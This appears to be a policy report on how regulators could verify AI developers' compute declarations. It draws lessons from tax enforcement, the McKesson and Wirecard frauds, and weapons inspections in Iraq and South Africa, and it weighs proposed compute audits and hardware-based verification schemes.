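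### How many people would have to keep quiet

An employer and its workers could cheat together by reporting lower wages and sharing the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, model why this rarely happens in large firms. Each worker knows the true wage, and any one of them might reveal it after an argument with the boss, out of conscience or by accident. If each person has the same independent chance of doing so:

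chance that someone tells = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^number of people who know

If each person in a group has a 1% chance of telling in a given year, the chance that someone tells that year is 5% for a group of five, 39% for 50 and 95% for 300. If the chance per person is only 0.1%, it is 26% for a group of 300. These figures are illustrations, not estimates from the paper. Collusion is easiest among a few people who trust each other and keep little in writing.

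Large firms also need accurate business records to operate. A VoxDev review of tax research gives these records, and the number of informed employees and partners, as reasons third-party reporting works.

The Chilean results partly support the model, since smaller firms reacted more strongly to the audit letters and so had probably been hiding more. But smaller firms also sell more to consumers, who keep no receipts. In Pomeranz's more reliable test, this accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference, though she warns against reading much into the exact share. Even a developer with thousands of staff may be able to keep a secret, so a regulator should ask how many of them have the relevant records.

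A worker can check the wage an employer reported against the pay received, but few of the people who handle AI chips could spot a false declaration. A billing clerk at a cloud company can see that a developer rented 7 million H100-hours, but not whether the developer declared them. An engineer at the developer may know about a training run but not about the declaration. Only people who know both the compute used and the amount declared could notice that some is missing, and there might be fewer than ten of them.

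The regulator could increase the number of people able to notice an omission. Once a cloud company has replied to a confirmation request, the regulator could send it the developer's declared figure for its services and ask its billing and data-centre staff to report any difference. The regulator could also require the developer to show each training team the part of the declaration that covers its work. Some people who noticed an omission would still say nothing, particularly if they owned shares in the company.

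### How chip sellers and cloud companies differ from employers

Chip sellers and cloud companies, like Danish employers, keep records for their own reasons. They record what they supplied mainly to get paid, and mistakes cost them money, so their records ought to be at least as accurate as a payroll.

Suppliers of AI compute have much less reason to share their records with a regulator than Danish employers and banks, which have to report what they pay. The European rules require model developers, not their suppliers, to declare compute. Most Chilean firms didn't send in their books either, which suggests that this is less serious than it sounds. But the Chilean authority could demand the books in an audit, and firms knew it.

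There are also so few suppliers that a false report from one does far more damage than a false report from one employer among thousands. Suppliers that own shares in a developer could lose money if a regulator delayed its model. A buyer in the Chilean system would lose its deduction by helping the seller hide a sale, but a cloud company that helps a developer hide GPU-hours loses nothing unless it is caught.

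A regulator could recreate some of the conflict found in the VAT by making cloud companies account for how their own chips were used. A company that left 7 million hours out of its reply about one developer would have to explain how those hours were used. If it assigned them to another customer, that customer would have 7 million extra hours to explain and would probably object. The company could still say the chips were idle or that it used them itself. Either claim would be easy to believe from a large provider, because 7 million hours are a very small share of its total for the year.

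Tax authorities can also tolerate errors that a compute regulator can't. They collect money from millions of people, so getting 99% of wages right is a great success, and small errors lose little revenue. But a 1% error in a large developer's GPU-hours could hide a whole run above the legal threshold. The studies therefore give better evidence on where developers would hide a run than on whether matching records would find it.

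### Watching the lines that nobody else records

The table compares lines in a developer's GPU-hour balance with the closest case in the studies.

| Line in the balance | Record outside the developer | Closest case in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Seller's shipping list | Hong Kong's record of exports to China |
| Cloud hours rented | Provider's billing and metering data | Sales between Chilean firms |
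| Answering requests from paying businesses | Customers' bills, often with token counts | Sales between Chilean firms |
| Answering requests from free users and the developer's own staff | Usually none | Chilean sales to consumers |
| Idle time | Power readings, which give only a rough figure | Business costs in Ecuador |
| Exempt experiments | Usually none | Business costs in Ecuador |

Inference, or answering users' requests, can take up a large share of a developer's chips, so it deserves particular attention. Business customers pay by the token, so a regulator could confirm part of the token total with them. It would then have to convert tokens into GPU-hours, and the conversion depends on how efficiently the chips ran.

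Suppose a developer declares 350 million H100-hours of inference at 10% utilisation, on a model with 400 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter per token, those hours would produce about 160 trillion tokens. If the chips really ran at 12%, they could have produced the same tokens in 292 million hours. The other 58 million hours would be enough for eight runs of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and every customer's bill would still match the declaration.

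A regulator could test the claimed utilisation by having the developer answer a sample of requests on the same type of chip while an inspector timed it. The sample has to resemble ordinary traffic, because long and short prompts use the chips differently. The regulator can check idle time against metering and power records, as it can for rented chips. For experiments, it can ask for a list of the largest jobs, because a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP has to appear as one very large job or many related ones. A developer that reports only a yearly total for experiments can raise that total by whatever amount it needs, much as an Ecuadorian firm can raise its reported costs.

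## Frauds and weapons inspections in which records were checked

The tax studies measure the average behaviour of thousands of small firms. A regulator of AI developers will deal with far fewer and larger organisations, so it can also learn from individual cases in which someone checked a large organisation's declaration against outside records. Two of the cases below are company frauds, and three come from arms control.

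| Case | Declaration | Records compared | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson & Robbins, United States | $87 million of assets at the end of 1937 | Letters from suppliers | The letters were forgeries, and auditors accepted about $19 million of invented assets | 14 years of audits |
| Wirecard, Germany | €1.9 billion in escrow accounts | Letters from a trustee, and later replies from the banks | The banks had no such accounts | Four years after a doubtful reply in 2016 |
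| Iraq's biological programme | No offensive programme | Foreign sales records for the nutrients used to grow bacteria | Iraq had bought tonnes more than it could explain | Four years, but only seven months after inspectors asked other governments for sales records |
| South Africa's nuclear material | A full inventory in 1991 | Operating records of the uranium enrichment plants | No evidence of missing material | About a year for a first answer |
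| Iraq's old chemical weapons | All used or destroyed | An air force document | 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, but no hidden stockpile | More than a year of searching after the 2003 invasion |

### McKesson & Robbins

The 1937 accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, included $10 million of stock that didn't exist and $9 million that customers didn't owe. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for fraud. He and his three brothers invented the stock and the debts (SEC 1968, a collection that reprints the SEC's 1940 findings). On paper, the company bought raw drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. An agent sold the drugs abroad, and a private bank in Montreal collected the money. The brothers ran the suppliers, the agent and the bank.

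The auditors, Price Waterhouse, did seek outside evidence. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, they testified that all five suppliers had written directly to the firm's offices stating how much stock they held for McKesson. The letters were apparently forgeries. According to Foster and Strauch (2009) in *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference*, one brother wrote the suppliers' correspondence in Brooklyn, using a different typewriter for each invented company, and a typist in Montreal put it in new envelopes and posted it from there.

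Letters to the customers would probably have exposed the fraud, because the customers were real companies that had never bought the drugs. The auditors suggested this to Musica, who asked them not to write. They agreed that the letters were unnecessary, since the accounts seemed to show customers paying on time.

Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's president. The SEC disagreed. It wanted auditors to establish independently that the outside companies were reliable, rather than check more transactions, since a bigger sample would only have contained more forged documents. It also suggested making inquiries whenever a client buys large amounts from a few unknown suppliers.

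The auditors also spent too little time on the two units that contained the fraud. These units held 30% of the company's assets but got roughly 600 of the 21,000 hours the auditors worked on the 1937 accounts, or about 3%. A compute regulator could make the same mistake by dividing its time equally among a developer's sites when most of the unexplained GPU-hours are at one of them.

Bank records would not have settled the matter either. In the early years McKesson paid a total of $24.8 million for imaginary purchases, and all but $2.9 million came back disguised as payments from customers. An AI developer could use the same trick to make GPU-hours it had used look resold. It could send money to a company it secretly controls, which would then pay it for the hours.

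The fraud came to light because the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, wanted to turn some of the drug stock into cash and Musica kept resisting. Thompson found that nobody had insured the stock. He then took the auditors' copies of two credit reports on the sales agent to Dun & Bradstreet, which had supposedly written them, and learned that both were forgeries. The auditors had got them from the company's assistant treasurer, one of Musica's brothers. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in the shares in December 1938.

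Within a year, the American accounting profession had made attending stock counts and writing to customers normal audit practice. The new rules, reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), also called for the extra checks that auditors still make when an outside warehouse holds a large share of a company's goods. Until about 1935 McKesson claimed to keep the drugs at its own plant in Connecticut, where a count would have shown they were missing.

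Chip counts can also be faked. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced an indictment in the Supermicro smuggling case alleging that dummy servers were staged to mislead inspectors. Inspectors who count chips should therefore switch on a sample of the servers and check the chips' identities electronically, since a label doesn't prove which chip is present.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company audited by EY, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It said that partners in Asia handled payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee managed the escrow accounts that held the profits.

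EY came close to discovering the fraud in 2016, when it asked the trustee, Citadelle, about €150 million. Citadelle's first reply evidently didn't confirm the money. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that another department would surely send a second one. According to The Irish Times (2023), Citadelle confirmed the full amount the same day, in an email to Wirecard rather than directly to EY. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran a Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, later told a Munich court that he had forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name in the following years.

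EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Its evidence for the Asian revenue was no better than its evidence for the cash. Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, found that Wirecard's 2018 data weren't detailed enough to check individual payments. EY seems to have tested the revenue only through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Agreement between Wirecard, the partners and the trustee was weak evidence because all three may have been part of the fraud.

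In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved from a bank in Singapore to two banks in the Philippines. EY contacted the Philippine banks during its next audit, and they replied that the account numbers didn't match any account (Philstar, 2020). The Bank of the Philippine Islands told EY that the document certifying the balance was "bogus" (Inquirer, *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*). The Singapore bank, OCBC, said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard admitted on 22 June 2020 that the €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency three days later.

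Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in the country for two years. A Singapore court has since convicted two men over false letters about the escrow money. Prosecutors said the man who prepared the letters meant to deceive Wirecard's auditors.

### Making a confirmation reliable

McKesson's auditors received confirmation letters directly from suppliers, but the suppliers didn't exist. At Wirecard, the trustee was a real company, but it sent a crucial reply through Wirecard, and its later confirmations were false. A regulator that asks a cloud company or reseller about GPU-hours has to communicate with that company directly and also check that it is real, independent and in a position to know.

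Suppose a developer has 20 million unexplained H100-hours and says that it resold them to a small company in Singapore for $40 million. The company writes to the regulator and agrees. The regulator should then take these steps:

- **Find the company independently.** It should take the address from a public register and not from the developer, then check when the company was founded, who owns it and who its directors are.
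- **Ask where the money came from.** If the company paid with a loan from one of the developer's affiliates, the payment proves very little.
- **Ask what it did with the hours.** A reseller should have customers of its own, and they can say what they received. An AI company should have staff who ran the jobs.
- **Go to whoever holds the chips.** The data-centre operator can say whose accounts used the machines on the dates in question, just as the Philippine banks could say whether the accounts existed.

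The last of these is probably the most useful. EY relied for years on a trustee's claim to have money in a bank, and the fraud collapsed soon after the banks themselves replied. A confirmation from an intermediary is a reason to check directly with the company behind it.

### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological programme.

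A weapons programme needs growth media, which are mixtures of nutrients, to grow bacteria in bulk. Hospitals use small amounts of the same products to test samples from patients. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological work and tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, according to FAS, an American research group that tracks weapons programmes.

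In December it asked a handful of governments about sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA writes that Israel reportedly supplied copies of documents showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq 10 tons in the 1980s. The inspectors estimated that Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, so Oxoid alone had sold enough for about 50 years.

Iraq said that it had sent much of the growth media to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991. This explanation was convenient for Iraq because nobody could count what had burned.

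The inspectors didn't accept Iraq's story and kept pressing. On 1 July 1995, UNSCOM head Rolf Ekeus announced that Iraq had provided information about its biological arsenal, including what had happened to 17 tonnes of growth media (*Unveiling the horrors*, Down To Earth, 1995).

Iraq admitted much more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamal, the general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and UNSCOM received a large cache of documents. In October Ekeus reported that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and prepared them for use, according to the UN summary *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*.

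The sales records showed that Iraq's declaration was incomplete, but not what Iraq had made. UNSCOM needed interviews with more than 50 Iraqi staff, documents and Iraq's own admissions to learn that. In January 1999, UNSCOM (1999) said it still couldn't present a balance for the biological programme, because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. A regulator may similarly be able to prove that a developer hid a cloud contract without finding out which model the developer trained.

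The foreign records were valuable mainly because Iraq couldn't alter them, but the inspectors first had to find the sellers. UNMOVIC (2005), the body that replaced UNSCOM, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's weapons programmes from the mid-1970s to 1990. Payment records helped. In April 1994 Iraq gave UNSCOM's chemical inspectors a handwritten list of letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay for imports, and UNSCOM called this a "major breakthrough", according to the chronology by CBW Events. Governments could be slow to answer, and UNSCOM was still waiting for some replies in 1999. A compute regulator will also have to ask some sellers abroad, and it may need other governments to ask them on its behalf.

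UNSCOM also trusted some of its balances too much. On 20 June 1995, less than two months before Hussein Kamal left Iraq, it told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining uncertainties didn't look like an effort to hide weapons. By October, UNSCOM (1995) had to revise some of its assessments because new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations. A small unexplained balance may just mean that the declaration and the records omit the same things.

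### South Africa's nuclear inventory

In September 1991, South Africa signed an agreement that opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA. It then declared its facilities and its stock of nuclear material. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

Inspectors could weigh the uranium South Africa showed them, but this wouldn't reveal any it had kept back, so they had to work out how much its enrichment plants could have produced. A participant calls this the central question of the investigation in a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account by two IAEA officials and a former colleague, describes a search through the plants' old operating and accounting records and through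 facilities that had already closed.

The calculation is very sensitive to small errors. Enrichment plants concentrate uranium-235, which makes up about 0.711% of natural uranium, and leave some in the waste. A plant that processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium receives about 711 kg of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.4% uranium-235, about 310 kg went into the product. If the true figure is 0.375%, the product received 25 kg more, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. Similarly, a small error in the assumed utilisation of a developer's chips can hide a training run.

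By September 1992 the IAEA had reported that it found no evidence of missing material in South Africa. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. It had melted down several hundred kilograms of uranium from the weapons and included it in the stock it declared in 1991. The inventory could therefore be complete even though the world had not known about the weapons, because the balance covered quantities of material and not their past use. The IAEA had to extend its investigation to the weapons programme, and years later it concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

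South Africa had decided to disarm before the inspectors arrived, and it gave them its archives and access to its closed plants. Without that cooperation, the inspectors could hardly have reconstructed years of production. A developer that wants to prove that its declaration is complete can likewise help by keeping its job logs and chip records, but a regulator can't expect the same help from a developer that is hiding a run.

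### The weapons that Iraq didn't have

Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991. It had done much of this without inspectors present and could provide few records, so UN inspectors spent years trying to confirm the quantities.

In January 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix said the inspectors had to treat it as unaccounted for unless Iraq could show otherwise.

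Nine days later Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited the same 6,500 bombs in arguing that Iraq was hiding weapons. Blix warned the Council in February not to jump to the conclusion that the missing items existed, though he didn't rule it out. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country for more than a year. It found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpile, and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

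The gap between the two figures for the bombs had several possible explanations. The declaration might have been wrong, the document might have been incomplete, or Iraq might have destroyed bombs without recording it. Governments had reasons to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons, because it had lied about its biological programme until 1995, but those lies didn't make a gap in the records evidence of a weapon. Governments also relied on intelligence reports, many of which turned out to be false, so the missing quantities were only part of the case for war.

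A compute regulator should treat an unexplained balance as a reason to ask more questions. If a developer can't account for 2,000 chips, it may have scrapped them without keeping the recycler's certificates. The regulator could search for the chips at other sites and ask known dealers about the serial numbers. If it finds nothing, it shouldn't announce that the developer has a secret cluster. A separate penalty for failing to keep records would let the regulator punish the developer for something it can prove, and would give companies a reason to keep the evidence that would clear them.

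### How often frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes every two years, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first revealed the fraud in 43% of the cases, and more than half of these tips came from employees, according to Professional Security (2026). The typical fraud lasted 12 months. In the previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also revealed 43% of the frauds, more than three times the share of the next most common method. Customers provided 21% of those tips and suppliers 11%.

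These figures support giving staff at cloud companies and chip sellers a safe way to contact a regulator, but they probably overstate how often insiders would report a false compute declaration. ACFE studies frauds that people commit against the organisation they work for, so an employee who reports one is usually protecting the employer, whereas reporting a hidden training run may harm the employer.

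ACFE can count only the frauds that somebody discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how many stay hidden by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so existing frauds were more likely to surface. Comparing these clients with other companies, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Misleading investors is also different from misleading a compute regulator, so the 10% is only a rough guide.

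Suppose 10 out of 100 compute declarations hide a run. A test that detects 80% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest developers would raise 17 alarms, eight of them correct and nine false. A second test of those 17 developers, with the same error rates, would flag about six of the eight dishonest ones and one of the nine honest ones. Together the tests would miss nearly four of the original ten. These figures assume that the tests are independent, as a provider's metering data and a power company's readings usually are. McKesson's auditors had invoices, shipping notices and suppliers' letters that all agreed, but the same family had produced them.

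## Who can obtain the records: legal powers and proposed compute audits

Chip sellers, cloud companies and landlords hold records that could expose a false compute declaration, but those records are private, and contracts often require suppliers to keep customers' affairs confidential. A compute regulator therefore needs its own legal right to request them. In earlier cases of outside checking, Wirecard's auditor had its client's permission to write to the banks, and the weapons inspectors in Iraq had a Security Council mandate.

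### Powers that exist today

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to obtain these records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. If the Commission doubted a compute figure, that could include the provider's chip register and cloud bills. A provider that refuses, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million, about 35 times the cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

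The duty applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the Commission's AI Office. Lee Tiedrich, a former AI adviser at the US Commerce Department, said compliance is "not really negotiable" for companies doing business in Europe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

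Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from a model's provider, but not from the provider's suppliers. The Commission can ask a developer for its copy of a cloud invoice, but can't use Article 91 to ask the cloud company for the original. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, but not enter a data centre to count chips. So the Commission can check a declaration against the records the developer provides, but needs voluntary cooperation to check it against records held by others.

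Other bodies can already see the suppliers' records, but for purposes of their own:

| Who can ask | Who must answer | Chip purchases and cloud bills | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The developer's copies, if they bear on compliance | No power over suppliers under Article 91 |
| Financial auditor | The client. Suppliers usually reply if the client agrees | Yes, when they matter to the accounts | Must keep the client's records confidential |
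| US tax authority | Taxpayers and, by summons, their suppliers | Yes, when they matter to a tax bill | Can share tax information only in cases the law lists |
| US export-control agency | Exporters, who must keep records for five years | Chips sold abroad | Sales within the United States mostly fall outside |

The American measures add little to this so far. Illinois is due to start requiring audits of AI developers in 2028. An auditor hired by the developer works mainly from the developer's files, so it would see a chip seller's shipping list only if the developer asked for one or the law required it. The audits may never begin, because Broadband Breakfast describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would override state law on the safety of the most advanced models. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, so it can't oblige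 a cloud company or chip seller to hand over its records.

By early December 2026 there were more proposals but no new power over suppliers. In November Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed embedding independent safety monitors inside AI companies and letting state officials intervene if a model seemed likely to escape control. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a digest by an Australian think tank, calls the proposal a roadmap for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published five elements he thinks any AI law should contain and opposes a broad override of state laws.

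Companies could also agree to open their records to a shared auditor. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if rival developers agree to slow down together, American courts could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection. An audit alone restricts nothing, but if it exists to enforce a joint limit on research, the companies would probably want the government involved.

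### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most developed proposal for a compute audit comes from people who want to slow AI development, which they call pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses and that outside auditors verify the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the steps. Both appeared in the newsletter of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent endorsements.

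The company first logs every job on its chips in a database, with the GPU-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the log also names the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. For customer requests, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It also keeps the text of the exchange, except for customers with a no-storage agreement.

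Next the company converts the hours of its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the conversion ratio it uses can change the result. Suppose a company serves customers on 50,000 H100s and does research on 50,000 newer chips, each of which does the work of 2.5 H100s. Research then takes 71% of its compute. If the company rates the newer chips at only 2 H100s each, the reported share falls to 67%, even though it uses the chips in the same way. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would let outsiders redo the calculation.

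Staff and AI tools then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Any job that does counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define and has many edge cases. The company also estimates how much compute is idle because of spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

The company publishes the result about every two weeks. The table applies an example from Dean and Larsen's newsletter version to a fleet of 100,000 H100s, which has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. The last column shows what Dean and Larsen would like a company to move to.

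| Use of compute | Share now | GPU-hours in two weeks | Share after slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 million | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges later used for training | 2% | 0.7 million | 1% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million | 11% |
| Research that raises capabilities | 64% | 21.5 million | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 1.3 million | 11% |
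| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million | 7% |

The short period helps for the same reason a monthly balance does. A company that completed a 10^25 FLOP run in two weeks, at 40% utilisation, would have to explain how it used a fifth of its chips.

The disclosure would also describe about 30 research projects that the company classified as not raising capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This is better than drawing contracts with equal odds, because splitting a job doesn't help to hide it. If a disguised training run takes 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 will include part of it about 96% of the time, whether the company logs it as one project or twenty. The weakness is that the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor has to inspect the chosen projects' code and data to check them.

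Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later include it in their financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. In the United States, chief executives must certify the annual and quarterly reports of listed companies, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. These reports are an imperfect fit because they come out at most four times a year, private developers don't file them, and the law mainly protects investors, while a hidden run would usually cost too little to matter to them.

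### Compute the auditors can't see

According to Lifland, auditors have to verify that the compute they can see is allocated as declared, and that the company isn't using any compute outside their view. Lifland's best guess is that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs auditors to verify how much compute a company has as well as how the company divides it, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.

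The job database can't reveal a cluster that the company never connected to it. The financial records described in earlier sections can help because they track payments, deliveries and leases. Suppose the database covers 100,000 chips, but the asset register, cloud contracts and leases list 108,000 in total. The other 8,000 chips could supply 2.7 million GPU-hours every two weeks, and the auditor can ask for their serial numbers, location and job logs.

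Payments can also reveal work done on someone else's chips. Lifland points out that a company under a research limit could use other companies' models to do its research. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about external compute, because a company could exploit it without lying outright. The work would never appear in the company's database, but the company would have an invoice from the supplier unless it paid by barter.

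Financial auditors already see many of the contracts that matter. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, discusses EY's published comments on Meta's Louisiana data-centre venture. Investors couldn't judge whether Meta should include the venture in its accounts, because this depended on private agreements that only insiders and EY, as auditor, had read. A compute auditor with EY's file could also learn who has the right to use the site. Confidentiality rules would normally prevent EY from sharing the file, so the compute auditor would need Meta's consent or a law requiring EY to share it.

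Financial records are almost no help in verifying how the company uses the compute that auditors can see. Dean and Larsen say misclassified research is the other loophole that needs no explicit deception.

### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. No company with a strong reason to evade the full scheme has tried it, so the 6% is a forecast. In the newsletter version, they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

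The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. The table shows three readings for 100,000 H100s, which have 876 million GPU-hours available a year. One uses the limit that Dean and Larsen discuss, which would cap research that raises capabilities at 15% of a company's compute.

| 6% of | Error in GPU-hours a year | Runs of 10^25 FLOP that would fit, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
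| All compute | 52.6 million | 7.6 |
| Capabilities research at its share in the example (64%) | 33.6 million | 4.8 |
| Capabilities research under a 15% limit | 7.9 million | 1.1 |

Even on the most favourable reading, the error is large enough to cover a run at the European threshold. If the error applies to all compute, it is equivalent to 6,000 unaccounted-for chips, which could finish such a run in 48 days. A run at the New York threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fit within a year's error only if utilisation were above about 53%.

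A 6% error matters less for Dean and Larsen's plan than for a regulator enforcing a threshold, because they want to reduce the total amount of research, and a single hidden run adds little to that total. A company allowed 15% of its compute for capabilities research could use 21%, which is 40% more than its allowance but about a third of the 64% in the example. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves by a year. A company that cheated by the full 6% would presumably shorten that delay but not eliminate it.

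Purchase records could reduce the error if much of it comes from hidden chips, because an auditor can count chips almost exactly, but not if most of it comes from disputes over which research raises capabilities. An auditor should therefore publish separate figures for unexplained chips and disputed classifications, since a regulator can follow up on unexplained chips by writing to the sellers.

### Auditors or measurements

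Whether audits are enough depends on who might be cheating. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that they could be enough within one country. If the government imposes harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The group would still prefer auditors inside the company with a privileged employee's access. It recommends software checks as an extra safeguard, and thinks a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres to defeat them.

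The argument is strong because a company doesn't control the people around it. Its engineers can resign and talk to a reporter, its suppliers answer to their own shareholders, and a court can send its executives to prison. Few executives would risk prison to gain a few months on a competitor. The frauds in the last section are the main evidence against this argument, since Wirecard's managers also risked prison and deceived their auditors for years. But EY's staff visited Wirecard as outsiders and accepted the documents it gave them. Auditors who can query the job database themselves would be harder to fool.

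The audits would need legal backing, and AI Futures Project says that an agency able to compel them may require an act of Congress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. AI Futures Project thinks limits on compute are fairly safe from misuse, because they apply equally to every company and a bribed official would have to ignore a plain breach.

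The same safeguards fail between governments that distrust each other. A state that wanted to hide a training run could order the developer to lie and threaten anyone who reported it. It could also tell the power company, the customs office and the banks what to report. An inspector might then receive five sets of records that agree with each other but all come from one source, as McKesson's auditors did. AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware-based checks, such as taps on data-centre networks, before any international agreement.

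*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how such checks could work. As in the fingerprinting proposal above, taps record traffic, and the inspectors get a signed digital fingerprint of each recording while the operator keeps the recording. The inspectors pick random samples, and the operator must produce the data behind them. Computers with no outside connection then test whether the declared work would have generated that traffic. The operator's secrets stay on site, and the design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. It uses tamper-evident seals and keys built into chips, but never as the only defence.

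The design's main advantage over an audit is that it collects evidence from the machines while they are working, before anyone knows which part the inspectors will ask for. A physical measurement can be even more independent, but Kimpson's test of a GPU's electric current missed hidden training, without any warning, when the operator had run some training during the recordings used to calibrate the test.

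False alarms could be dangerous between governments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the MIRI-hosted design, cites the false belief that Iraq still had weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous signals. It proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more, until they establish whether the cause was a technical fault or deliberate cheating.

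*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert who used AI tools for the research, concludes that the technical methods for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. If a treaty to pause training were signed today, enforcing it would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A government could, however, order its own companies to produce their chip registers and cloud bills as soon as it had the legal power.

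Taps also record activity only at data centres where somebody has installed them, so distrustful states would still need supply records. These would preferably come from foreign foundries and memory makers, because the suspected government can't alter those companies' records.

### Who pays the auditor, and what it may publish

A company normally chooses and pays its own financial auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor and has barred the auditor from selling the company most kinds of consulting, but the company still pays for the audit.

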